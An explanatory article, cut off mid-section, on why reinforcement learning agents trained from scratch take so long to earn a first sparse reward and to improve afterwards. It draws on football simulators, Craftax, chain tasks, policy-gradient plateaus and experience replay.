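# How long reinforcement learning from scratch takes to start scoring when rewards are sparse

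## Learning from scratch with a reward that rarely comes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to try actions to find out which ones lead to reward. If reward comes only for a rare success, an untrained program has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds.

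*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) released a simulator of eleven-a-side football in which a program controls one player at a time. Ten times per second of play, the program picks one of 19 actions, including running in eight directions, three kinds of pass, a shot and a sliding tackle. The natural reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. An untrained program picks actions more or less at random, but to score it has to get past a defence and beat a goalkeeper. Kurach and colleagues warn that this can make the reward hard to observe early in training. The simulator is still used as a hard test, and the football experiments in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use only the reward for goals, the more challenging of the simulator's two reward schemes.

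### The basic terms

The agent is the program that chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it deals with, such as the ball, opponents and referee. A step is one action and the environment's response to it. The state is the situation at a given moment. One of the football simulator's formats describes it with 115 numbers, which cover the players' positions, the ball's direction and who has possession. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. An episode is one attempt from a starting position to an end. In the simulator, it can be a full match of 3,000 steps (five minutes of play) or a short drill that stops when a goal is scored, when the ball is lost or after 400 steps.

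What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses γ = 0.99 as an example. A reward of 1 then counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. Murphy adds that, as a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor 1 − 1/T behaves as if it would run for about T steps.

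When Kurach and colleagues trained football agents with a reward only for goals, they tuned the discount factor for each learning algorithm and ended up with values between 0.993 and 0.999. By Murphy's rule, these correspond to about 14 and 100 seconds of play. With γ = 0.993, a goal 100 steps ahead is worth about half as much as an immediate one, and a goal 1,000 steps ahead is worth less than a thousandth as much.

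### Two ways to learn from a reward

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, and the algorithm then goes back over the steps and makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy, and π(a | s) for the probability the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable, and the learning rate α sets the size of the move. If a shot happens to go in, shooting from that position becomes more likely, but so does everything else the player did on the way, including any pointless turns. Useful actions precede goals more often than accidental ones, but it takes many episodes for this difference to show. Murphy notes that this makes the estimates very noisy and learning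 slow. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, roughly what the agent could have expected anyway, so that only better-than-usual results strengthen an action.

By the same formula, if every reward in an episode is zero, as can happen before the first success, G is zero at every step and the reward doesn't change the parameters. The footballer can learn a little before it first scores, because conceding a goal gives it a reward of −1 and makes the preceding actions less likely, but at best this teaches it to defend.

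Value-based methods take a different route. They estimate a quantity Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. The best-known of them is Q-learning, whose update Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, write in this form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

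After each step, the algorithm computes a new estimate by adding the reward r it just received to the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one. Value therefore spreads backwards from the reward, one state at a time.

Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares, with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. With γ = 0.9, the correct values for walking towards the goal are 1 from the last square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the first. With γ = 1, all the correct values would be 1 whichever way the agent walked, so they would give it no reason to prefer walking towards the goal. If all estimates start at zero and the agent updates them as it walks, the bracket in the formula is zero everywhere until the agent first reaches the goal. That first arrival changes only the value of the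 last square, because every earlier update looked ahead to a zero. The middle square's value first changes on the second arrival, and the first square's on the third. A neural network's initial estimates are not exactly zero, but they contain no information about where the goal is.

A value-based agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but it sometimes acts at random because it would otherwise never discover better actions. Many algorithms combine the two families. Hausknecht and Stone's agent, for example, is an "actor-critic", with one network that chooses actions and another that estimates their value. They had it act entirely at random at first, then lowered the share of random actions to a tenth over the first 10,000 updates. Until any of these agents receives a reward, it depends mostly on chance to find one.

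### Sparse rewards, shaped rewards and "from scratch"

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and comes only for rare events, such as a goal. How rarely it comes depends on how well the agent plays. Under the same reward rule, a competent football team earns the reward for a goal several times a match, while a team acting at random may play many matches without earning it. A useful measure is therefore the hit probability, which is the chance that one episode under the current policy earns the reward. A shaped reward, or dense reward, adds a reward for progress, such as moving the ball closer to the opponent's goal. In Murphy's notation, the agent receives r′ = r + F instead of r, where F is the designer's addition.

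"From scratch" means that training begins with a randomly initialised policy, without expert demonstrations or earlier training on another task. The reward can still be shaped, as it was for the agent that Hausknecht and Stone describe as learning from scratch. Their task was Half Field Offense, a simplified two-dimensional football game, with one attacker, an empty goal, and the player and ball placed at random in the attacking half. They shaped the reward reluctantly, because acting at random was "exceedingly unlikely to yield even a single goal" in any reasonable time. That judgement applies only to random exploration. In *Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent with an added drive to explore learned to score in Half Field Offense from a reward for goals alone.

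An agent can also start from scratch in an environment that already supplies much of the skill. In Google Research Football, a hand-written program moves the teammates, and the agent can make a short pass with a single action, without learning how to execute it. Kurach and colleagues at first included an action for switching to another player in defence. They removed it after seeing policies use it to hand control back to the built-in program, which could already defend.

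### Three waits that are easy to confuse

The time an agent takes to learn to score can mean the time until its first goal, until it scores reliably, or until it plays well. These times can differ by a factor of hundreds and depend on different things.

The wait for the first goal is inversely proportional to the untrained policy's probability of scoring. Until then, the learning algorithm has little influence except through how it explores, because it has no successes to learn from. Once goals start to arrive, the time to reliable scoring depends heavily on the algorithm and on how reliability is defined. Strength of play can only be measured against some standard, and changing the opponent can change the training time by hundreds of millions of steps.

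In Half Field Offense, even with the shaped reward, the agents began scoring around episode 10,000, and training continued to about episode 20,000. Hausknecht and Stone then tested seven trained agents for 100 episodes each. All seven could score, and three scored more reliably than the program that had won the 2012 RoboCup simulation championship. The result is impressive, but the goal was empty, and they left scoring against a goalkeeper to future work.

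The spread is even wider in the football simulator. Kurach and colleagues rewarded two policy gradient algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, only for goals. Both mastered drills with an empty goal within 1 million steps, but in most drills with a goalkeeper, progress appeared only after 5 to 50 million steps. In full matches against the easy opponent, IMPALA had an average goal difference of −0.01 after 20 million steps and +5.14 after 500 million. Against the medium opponent, it was still losing after 500 million steps, with an average goal difference of −0.36.

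None of these match figures shows when the first goal came. An average goal difference near zero could mean that a player neither scores nor concedes, or that it does both at the same rate. Published learning curves mostly track average performance, so direct measurements are hardest to find for the first of the three waits.

### Steps, frames, episodes and hours

Researchers count experience in several units, and a figure in one of them often cannot be set beside a figure in another.

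Episodes are the most natural unit for measuring training, but perhaps the most misleading. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a study of how researchers measure learning on Atari video games, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out that episode lengths differ from game to game. In many games, a better player also survives longer, so if two agents have each played 5,000 episodes, the one that learned faster may have had much more practice.

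Counting frames, the successive images of the game, avoids this but introduces another ambiguity. Most Atari agents choose an action only once every few frames, most commonly every four, and the program repeats it in between. *Go-Explore* (2019) therefore distinguishes "game frames", which the game produces, from "training frames", which the agent sees and acts on. It can be hard to tell which kind a reported number refers to. With four frames per action, "200 million frames" could mean 200 million decisions or 50 million. The number of repeats also affects exploration, because a random player that holds each direction for longer will wander further. Machado and colleagues recommend counting the skipped frames too, because how often the agent acts is itself a design choice.

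Readers can convert episodes into steps when researchers give enough detail. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), an episode lasts at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, and the agent acts on every fifth frame. A training run of 5,000 episodes is therefore at most 90 million frames, which is 18 million steps or 417 hours of play. Hausknecht and Stone's 20,000 episodes, with a limit of 500 steps each, come to no more than 10 million steps. Their agent played four times as many episodes as the Atari agent, but its maximum number of steps is little more than half as large. They also give the length of the run as 3 million iterations, which equals the number of steps only if the program performs exactly one round of learning per step.

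Computing time differs from the amount of practice an agent needs, because it also depends on the algorithm and the hardware. The football simulator can produce about 140 million steps a day on a single six-core machine. At ten steps per second, 500 million steps are about 19 months of uninterrupted football, which such a machine could simulate in under four days, not counting the time for learning. Hausknecht and Stone needed three days on a graphics processor to train one agent. *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (2018) reports about one hour on two ordinary processors for a different algorithm on the same task, with the same kind of shaped reward. The second method clearly took less computing, but that doesn't mean it needed a seventieth of the practice.

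Steps are the best common unit for the comparisons that follow, together with episode length and frames per action where known.

### Waiting, or changing the problem

If an agent has not yet scored, its designer can keep training it and leave the reward exactly as intended. A few hundred million steps may be practical in a fast simulator, but not on a physical robot, which cannot play 19 months of football in four days. If the hit probability is low enough, no simulator is fast enough.

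The alternative is to change something so that success comes sooner. Extra reward for progress gives the agent feedback from the first minutes, but the agent then maximises the combined reward instead of the original one. In Murphy's example, a player given a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The designer can give a bonus for reaching new situations without defining progress, but this also rewards something other than goals. A curriculum keeps the reward for goals unchanged and makes scoring easier by changing the starting positions, the task or the opponent. The agent scores early, but what it learns may not carry over to the real match. The designer can also replace the random starting policy with one that has already learned from demonstrations or another task. This raises the probability of scoring before training begins, but the agent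 inherits any habits from the earlier training and no longer learns from scratch.

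## How long a random player waits for its first reward

Before its first reward, an agent that learns from scratch has little to go on and plays more or less at random. The length of its wait is then a matter of probability. Suppose that the policy doesn't change during the wait, and that every episode has the same hit probability p, whatever happened in earlier episodes. The chance of at least one success in K episodes is

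1 − (1 − p)^K

and the first success takes 1/p episodes on average. If one random episode in a thousand ends in a goal, the average wait for a goal is 1,000 episodes.

Individual waits vary a lot around this average. With p = 0.001, half of all agents score within 693 episodes, but 37% are still waiting after 1,000, so two identical training runs can start learning at very different times through luck alone. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p episodes, or 3,000 in this case. This is because the chance of failing K times in a row, (1 − p)^K, is close to e^(−pK) when p is small, and that falls to 0.05 when K is ln 20 / p. Past failures don't change the chance of success, so an agent that has already failed 1,000 times still has 1,000 episodes to go on average. Running a hundred simulators in parallel shortens the wait in hours but doesn't reduce the total number of episodes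 needed.

The same formula applies to language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) considers a model that attempts each problem K times. If every attempt fails, GRPO, a training algorithm that compares the attempts with one another, gets no signal from the reward. Giving the model hints on some attempts raises its chance of finding a right answer if and only if an attempt with a hint is more likely to succeed than one without.

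### When every choice has to be right

Suppose an agent is rewarded only if it picks the right one of two actions N times in a row. A random player does this with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average to get its first reward. That is 1,024 episodes for N = 10 and about a million for N = 20.

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) uses a chain of this kind, in which a wrong move ends the episode and only the last state gives a reward. Half of a random player's episodes end at the first move, and the average episode lasts just under two steps. The expected total to reach the first reward is 2^(N+1) − 2 steps, or about 2.1 million for N = 20.

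In a version by Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, a boat starts in the top left corner of a square grid with N rows. At every step it sinks by one row and moves left or right. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the agent can open it only by choosing "right" all N times. Every episode lasts N steps, so for N = 20 the average wait is again about a million episodes, but this time 21 million steps. For N = 50 it is 2^50 episodes, which is about 1.1 quadrillion. (Osband and colleagues write "over a quintillion", which is nearly a thousand times too many.)

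The exponential wait comes from playing at random, since the task is easy for an agent that explores with a plan. Osband and colleagues describe an agent that remembers which action moves it right in each cell it has visited, and takes that action whenever it can. It gets at least one cell further in every episode, so it opens the chest within N episodes, and in (N + 1)/2 on average.

With more than two actions to choose from, the average wait grows faster as the number of steps increases. If only one of the football simulator's 19 actions were right at each step, a random player would need 19^5, or about 2.5 million, episodes on average to choose five right actions in a row. In the actual game, many different sequences of actions end in a goal, so researchers have to measure a random player's chance of scoring by having it play.

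Distance can have a similar effect when the agent has to hit a target in continuous space. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) derives that, for an agent that at first rarely hits its target, learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the squared distance between the agent's initial behaviour and the target. If a certain distance multiplies the learning time by 10, twice that distance multiplies it by about 10,000, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

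### When a mistake costs one step back

Now the agent is on a line of squares numbered from 0 to N, with the reward on square N. Each square again has one right action and one wrong one, but the wrong one only moves the agent back one square. There is a wall behind square 0, so the agent always moves forward from there.

Let h(i) be the expected number of steps from square i until the agent first reaches square i + 1. From square 0, this is 1. From any later square, the agent has an even chance of getting there in one step. Otherwise it has used up a step and stands on square i − 1, from where it must return to square i and try again. So

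h(i) = 1 + ½ [h(i − 1) + h(i)]

which simplifies to h(i) = h(i − 1) + 2. Advancing by one square therefore takes 1 step at first, then 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first N odd numbers add up to N². If a wrong move at the wall leaves the agent where it is, the total is N(N + 1), which is only slightly more.

| Right choices needed (N) | Expected steps if a mistake sends the agent back to the start | Expected steps if a mistake sends it back one square |
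|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 100 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | 400 |
| 50 | about 2.3 quadrillion | 2,500 |

At the football simulator's ten steps per second, the waits in the bottom row are about seven million years and about four minutes, although an agent that knew the way would need 50 steps in either case. The wait here depends far more on how far a mistake sets the agent back than on the length of the route.

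Liu and Brunskill (2018) generalize this in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*. They call a task's actions "locally symmetric" if every action that leads from one state to another has a matching action that leads back with the same probability. A random player then moves through a network of two-way links, and the share of time it spends in any one state doesn't become exponentially small. Many grid mazes meet this condition. But in the chain where every mistake leads back to the start, the share of time halves with each further state.

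Liu and Brunskill also use the idea to explain why simple exploration works in the Atari game *Pong* but fails in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where dying sends the player back to the starting point. *Pong* restarts too, but from more varied situations. The argument for *Pong* is rough because it reduces the game to the ball's angle of arrival and leaves out its speed.

A time limit can make even the line of squares very hard. If N is 50 and the episode ends after 100 steps, a random player reaches the reward less than once in a million episodes. Without the limit, it would take 2,500 steps on average. Each restart erases the player's progress, as a mistake does in the chain.

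The difficulty of a task therefore can't be judged by the share of its moves that earn a reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) gives an example with 101 possible moves between states, of which 3 lead to the goal. Deleting one to four of the unrewarded moves raised the rewarded share slightly, to as much as 3 in 97, but a random player then reached the goal less often.

### Why small random deviations help little

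Value-based agents that occasionally act at random usually follow the ε-greedy rule. They choose a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the one with the lower estimated value 5% of the time.

Suppose an agent's estimates favour the wrong action at each of ten choices in a chain, so that it picks the right one only 5% of the time. It then gets all ten right about once in ten trillion episodes (0.05^10), while a completely random player succeeds once in 1,024. An agent can easily learn such misleading estimates. In Osband and colleagues' grid, each move right towards the chest carries a small penalty, so an agent that has never opened the chest learns to go left.

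Small deviations from the policy are much more useful when it already makes most of the right choices. If the agent has learned the first nine choices and is wrong only about the tenth, its chance of reaching the reward is 0.95^9 × 0.05, or about 3% per episode.

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) shows the limitation on an open grid. The agent's greedy policy was to walk straight down from the middle of the top edge. With ε at 0.5 or below, it almost never left a narrow band around that path. Even with completely random actions, it took a very long time to reach the bottom corners, because random moves left and right mostly cancel out. Dabney and colleagues repeated each randomly chosen action for a random number of steps, which improved exploration in many environments. Repetition helps in open spaces, where the agent has to keep going in one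 direction, but it would not help in a chain where the right action changes from state to state.

A neural network can also produce persistent behaviour by accident. In one version of Moerland and colleagues' chain, the right action is the same in every state, and an ε-greedy agent solved the task despite the exponential wait predicted by the formula 2^N. Their explanation is that a network that comes to favour an action in one state tends to favour it in others too. The formula assumes a separate coin toss at every choice, so it can overestimate the wait in tasks with a simple, repetitive solution. However, *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes ε-greedy exploration with a small ε as unlikely to find long, specific paths in a reasonable time.

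### Cover time

For tasks more complicated than a line of states, researchers can draw the states as points in a graph and link two points if a single action leads from one to the other. A random player then takes a random walk on the graph. The hitting time is the number of steps it takes to reach a particular state, and the cover time is the number it takes to visit every state.

*Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses the expected cover time, the average number of steps the agent takes to visit every state, as an upper limit on the average wait for a reward whose location is unknown. Once the agent has visited every state, it must have visited the rewarded one. On the line of squares, the agent always reaches the farthest square last, so the expected cover time from the start is the same N² steps.

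For any connected graph with two-way links, the expected cover time grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the number of links, according to known results reviewed in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025). If each state has only a few links, this bound is proportional to the square of the number of states. The bound doesn't hold for graphs with one-way links, where cover time can grow much faster, as it does in the chain that returns to its start.

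Bottlenecks lengthen the wait. Jinnai and colleagues use the bound

expected cover time ≤ about n² ln n / λ₂

where n is the number of states and λ₂ is a number calculated from the graph that measures how well connected it is. In a maze of four rooms joined by doorways, λ₂ was 0.023 and a random walk took 1,094.8 steps on average to visit every square. Jinnai and colleagues then added eight "options", which are ready-made routes that the agent can choose as if they were single actions. Each route connected two distant parts of the maze. This raised λ₂ to 0.065 and cut the expected cover time to 672.0 steps. The saving in actual moves is probably smaller, because each route enters the graph as a single link even when it is many squares long. The method also needs a map of the states, which the agent must have from the start or learn by exploring.

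Cover time is less informative for large games. A situation described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible states, and the square of that is a trillion. A football agent will never visit every arrangement of players and ball, but it can score without doing so because a great many of those arrangements count as a goal. For such games, the practical approach is to let a random policy play and count its successes.

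### A thousand random episodes of Craftax

Daphne Cornelisse did this for Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through a dungeon. The full game has 43 actions and nine floors, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). The game also has 67 achievements, and each gives a reward the first time the player unlocks it in an episode.

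In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) let a randomly initialised network play 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. Some achievements were easy to reach, such as waking up, placing a plant and making a wooden pickaxe. The estimated probability per episode was 0.01 for placing a stone and 0.004 for entering the dungeon. The network never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements.

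At these rates, a random player places its first stone after about 100 episodes on average and enters the dungeon after about 250. It needs about 750 episodes for a 95% chance of entering the dungeon at least once. The dungeon rate of 0.004 is based on only four successes in the sample, so the true average wait to enter the dungeon could plausibly be from about 100 to 900 episodes.

For the 53 achievements that never occurred, the sample gives only an upper limit on the hit probability. If an achievement has hit probability p, the chance of not seeing it in 1,000 episodes is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so p is unlikely to be above that for any one of them. The sample would probably look the same if p were 0.0002, one in a billion or zero. To show with the same confidence that p is below one in a million, Cornelisse would have needed about three million episodes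 without a success.

She concludes that these achievements require some learning and that the policy won't discover them by accident. This is probably true of most of them, but the count alone doesn't establish it. An achievement with p = 0.0005 would be missing from about 61% of such samples, even though a random player would unlock it once in 2,000 episodes on average. She later trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to two million episodes of 10,000 steps, which is enough for a random player to come across some very rare events.

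The rules of the game are better evidence. *SCALAR* (2026) notes that a player must kill eight orcs on the first dungeon floor before it can go deeper. A random player rarely enters the dungeon at all, and one that did would have to win eight fights with random actions to get past the first floor.

### How one skill brings the next reward within reach

The calculations so far assume a fixed policy. In Craftax the policy changes, because the agent learns from the easy achievements long before it finds the hard ones. Cornelisse therefore asks how likely the updated policy is to find new achievements by chance, and which ones it can now reach. She calls this reachability.

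She takes the term from Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, where it has a stricter meaning. They call a state reachable if at least one policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it during training. By that definition, the chest in the 50-row grid is reachable, even though a random player would need a quadrillion episodes to find it. Cornelisse is interested in what the agent's current policy is likely to find, which changes as the agent learns.

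Suppose a task consists of three skills, and an agent that has mastered the earlier ones discovers the next with probability 1/100 per episode. If only the third skill is rewarded, a random player must perform all three by luck in the same episode, which takes a million episodes on average. If each skill is rewarded and the agent learns it perfectly from one success, the three waits add up to an average of 300 episodes. Real agents need many successes to learn a skill, so the reduction is smaller, but the waits still add rather than multiply.

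The figures for entering the dungeon are weak evidence of this. Cornelisse's untrained network entered it in 0.4% of episodes, while most of the trained agents in *SCALAR* did so in 80–95%. *SCALAR* attributes its agents' success to the map being small enough for random exploration to reach the staircase before the agent dies. An untrained agent explores at random too, so the trained ones had plausibly learned to survive longer, which gave them more time to find the stairs.

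The agent can progress in this way only if there are rewards along the route. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested an agent without them in Craftium, a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft. The agent had to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, but was rewarded only for the diamond. PPO, the policy gradient algorithm that Kurach and colleagues also used for football, made negligible progress. When the researchers added automatically generated rewards for the intermediate stages, PPO learned the whole sequence.

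Craftax has such intermediate rewards built in, and an agent can get far with them. Cornelisse's final agent, a network with 14 million parameters, was trained from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps. It earned a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum, and reached level 6 of the dungeon. Less than a year earlier, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) had reported that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum. As late as February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) focused on the first four levels because, to its authors' knowledge, no algorithm trained on the game had gone beyond them.

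This took a lot of practice. The football simulator runs 140 million steps a day on one machine, so it would need more than four months to produce 20 billion. Craftax runs directly on graphics processors, which can simulate many games at once.

Even with that much experience, an agent may unlock an achievement in only some episodes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined a PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, a simpler, single-floor version of the game. After 10 billion steps, the agent unlocked almost every achievement in each episode, but it collected a diamond, one of the last achievements in the sequence, in only 35.0% of episodes.

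## Why learning stays slow after the first reward

An agent's second success usually takes almost as long to arrive as its first. Most policy gradient algorithms collect a batch of episodes, adjust the policy once, and then collect the next batch with the new policy. One success among hundreds of failures shifts the policy only a little, so the agent is only slightly more likely to succeed in the next batch.

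### Empty batches

Even after the first success, a batch of B episodes has a (1 − p)^B chance of containing no successes, where p is the chance that an episode succeeds. With p = 0.001, that is 37% for a batch of 1,000 episodes and 90% for one of 100.

A batch with no successes gives the agent no direction towards scoring. Under the plain policy gradient formula, the parameters wouldn't change, but in practice they often do. For example, a nonzero baseline adds noise, and many algorithms include a term that keeps the policy random. These changes can lower the probability of scoring as well as raise it. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so a success isn't enough by itself. In a simplified model in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, the policy doesn't change until a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure.

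Larger batches don't solve the problem. A batch of 10,000 episodes would contain about ten successes on average, and almost certainly at least one, but the agent would update its policy only a tenth as often as with batches of 1,000 over the same number of episodes.

### The plateau

The simplest case is an agent that makes one choice per episode and succeeds with probability p. A neural network usually produces such a probability from a number θ that can take any value:

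p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the agent succeeds half the time, and at θ = −6.9 it succeeds once in a thousand episodes. The slope of this curve is dp/dθ = p(1 − p). Gradient ascent on the expected reward, which here is just p, moves θ at a speed equal to the slope. The speed at which p itself improves is therefore the slope squared:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. One factor of p comes from the rarity of successes, since the agent learns only from them. The other comes from the fact that a given change in θ has little effect on p when p is close to zero.

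While p is small, the equation is nearly dp/dt = p², so the agent needs about 1/p units of time to get from a low success rate p to a high one. Starting from p = 0.001, it takes 1,013 units of time to reach a success rate of 50%. The agent spends 905 of them below 1% and only the last 13 above 10%. Its learning curve would look flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an update after every episode, 1,013 units correspond to about 10,000 episodes. The first success takes 1,000 episodes on average, so most of the 10,000 come after it. The agent needs about 5,000 episodes, seven of them successful, to raise its success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A higher learning rate would speed this up, but in a game with many actions it would also strengthen whatever else the agent happened to do in those few successful episodes.

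*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces one of the two factors of p to the fact that a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data. In supervised learning, a teacher gives the right answer every time, however bad the learner is, so θ rises at speed 1 − p instead of p(1 − p). p then takes 7.9 units of time to go from 0.1% to 50%, instead of 1,013.

Schaul and colleagues also show how plateaus can follow one another when a single network has to learn several things. Their smallest example has two situations with different right actions, and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both. As the agent improves in the first situation, it can get worse in the second, so it later starts learning the second from a lower success rate. When they increased the number of situations and actions to eight, training passed through a series of plateaus,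 each exponentially longer than the one before. The problem went away when they trained a separate network for each situation, or when the training data came from a player acting at random. Random data works in this example because a random player finds the right action often enough, which it wouldn't do in a long game.

### Many choices and one reward

Now suppose the agent has to make N independent choices and gets a reward only if all of them are right. It makes each one correctly with probability q, and each has its own parameter. Improving one choice helps only in episodes where the other N − 1 are also right, so the gradient for that choice is q^(N−1) × q(1 − q). Multiplying by the slope q(1 − q) once more gives

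dq/dt = q^(N+1)(1 − q)²

For N = 1, this is the equation for a single choice. If an agent starts with q = ½, its initial speed is 1/8,192 with ten choices and about 1/8,400,000 with twenty. A random player needs 2^N episodes on average to find the reward, and the plateau that follows grows almost as fast with N.

*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) derives the learning curve for a task of this kind. A single-layer network makes T yes-or-no decisions in an episode and receives a reward at the end if every decision was right. Its learning speed contains the factor P^(T−1), where P is the chance that a single decision is right. With P = ½ and T = 12, this factor is 1/2,048. The exponent is smaller than in the formula above because the network turns its parameters into decisions differently. In simulations, which closely matched the theory, performance plateaued and then jumped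 rapidly, and the plateau lengthened as T increased.

Patel and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. A penalty for failure gave the network something to learn from in every episode, but a large penalty could trap it in a poor policy. Rewarding the network for getting most of the decisions right sped up early learning but made its final decisions less accurate. They saw the same trade-off in a modified version of the video game *Bossfight*, where the agent had to dodge missiles for a fixed time. Agents with four lives learned faster at first, but agents with one life eventually did better when both had only one life.

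One might hope that the plateau is only a sampling problem, and that an algorithm with enough episodes to measure the gradient precisely would know where to go. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that this isn't so. They use a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each state and a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below ¼ in every state, and the chain is long enough, the exact gradient is no larger than

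(1/3)^(H/4)

For H = 600, this is less than 10^(−71). Even if the agent calculated its gradient without any sampling error, the gradient would be almost zero. A small gradient normally suggests that a policy is close to the best one nearby, but here the policy almost never gets the reward.

The proof covers methods that look for a better policy by following the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues note that some exploration algorithms solve the same chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length. These algorithms keep track of which states and actions they have tried, much like the agent that used memory to cross Osband and colleagues' grid.

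### How value spreads back from the reward

Value-based agents can learn a lot from a single success if they use it well, but simple Q-learning learns little from each one. In Murphy's corridor, value estimates spread back from the goal by only one square per arrival, so in a corridor of 50 squares, the estimate for the first square wouldn't change until the agent had reached the goal 50 times. Later arrivals come sooner, because the agent has already learned which way to move when it is close to the goal.

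Learning stays slow because the agent updates its estimates in order from the start towards the goal, while value has to spread backwards from the goal. Many agents therefore store their experience and learn from it again later, which is called experience replay. They usually draw the stored steps at random, which can also be slow.

*Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) illustrates the delay with an episode of five steps. The agent goes from state 1 to 2 and 3, returns to 2, goes to 3 again and finally reaches the reward in state 4. If it updates its estimates from the last step to the first, it learns the best policy in five updates. If it draws steps at random, it has to draw the last step first, then one of the two steps from 2 to 3, and then the step from 1 to 2. That takes 12.5 updates on average, because all other draws are wasted. For a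 direct route of 100 steps, updating backward takes 100 updates, and drawing at random takes 10,000 on average.

In *ReversedQ*, Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026) compared an existing algorithm with a version that makes the same updates in reverse order. They first tested both on a chain of 20 states, with a reward of 1 at the far end and a distracting reward of 0.05 at the start. The agent's moves went in the wrong direction a tenth of the time. Scores were based on all the reward collected during training, with 0% for a random player and 100% for a perfect one. The original algorithm scored 21.8%, and the reversed version scored 43.9%. In a second task, shaped like a combination lock, the average rose from 9.5% to 21.6%, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

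Rare successes also get lost among failures in the agent's memory. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a chain of n states in which a wrong action ends the episode. They fill the memory with every possible sequence of actions, giving it the same mixture a random player would collect. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) gives the size of such a memory as 2^(n+1) − 2 steps, with exactly one successful sequence. For n = 10, only one of the 2,046 steps shows the reward.

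An agent that draws from this memory at random needs 2,046 draws on average to find the rewarded step. The right step from the preceding state appears twice in the memory, the one before that four times, and so on. Even if each update moves the estimate all the way to its new value, it takes about 4,100 draws for the value to reach the start of the chain, compared with ten draws in the ideal order.

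No agent knows the ideal replay order in advance, so Schaul, Quan and colleagues give priority to the steps where the agent's estimate was furthest off. In Q-learning, this error is the term in brackets in the update formula. The chain took far fewer updates to learn with this rule, and an Atari agent using it did better than one with random replay in 41 of 49 games.

Replay and reverse updates reduce the experience an agent needs only after it has had a success, and only while that success is still in memory. The Atari agents kept their last million steps and replayed each one eight times on average. A memory of that size would hold about 333 full matches in the football simulator. If an agent scored in one match out of a thousand, its memory would contain no goal 72% of the time.

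### A model of learning to hit a target

Rare success and late reward tend to appear together. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (November 2026), John Vastola and Kanaka Rajan model them separately, as spatial sparsity, where few actions earn a high reward, and temporal sparsity, where the reward comes only after a sequence of actions.

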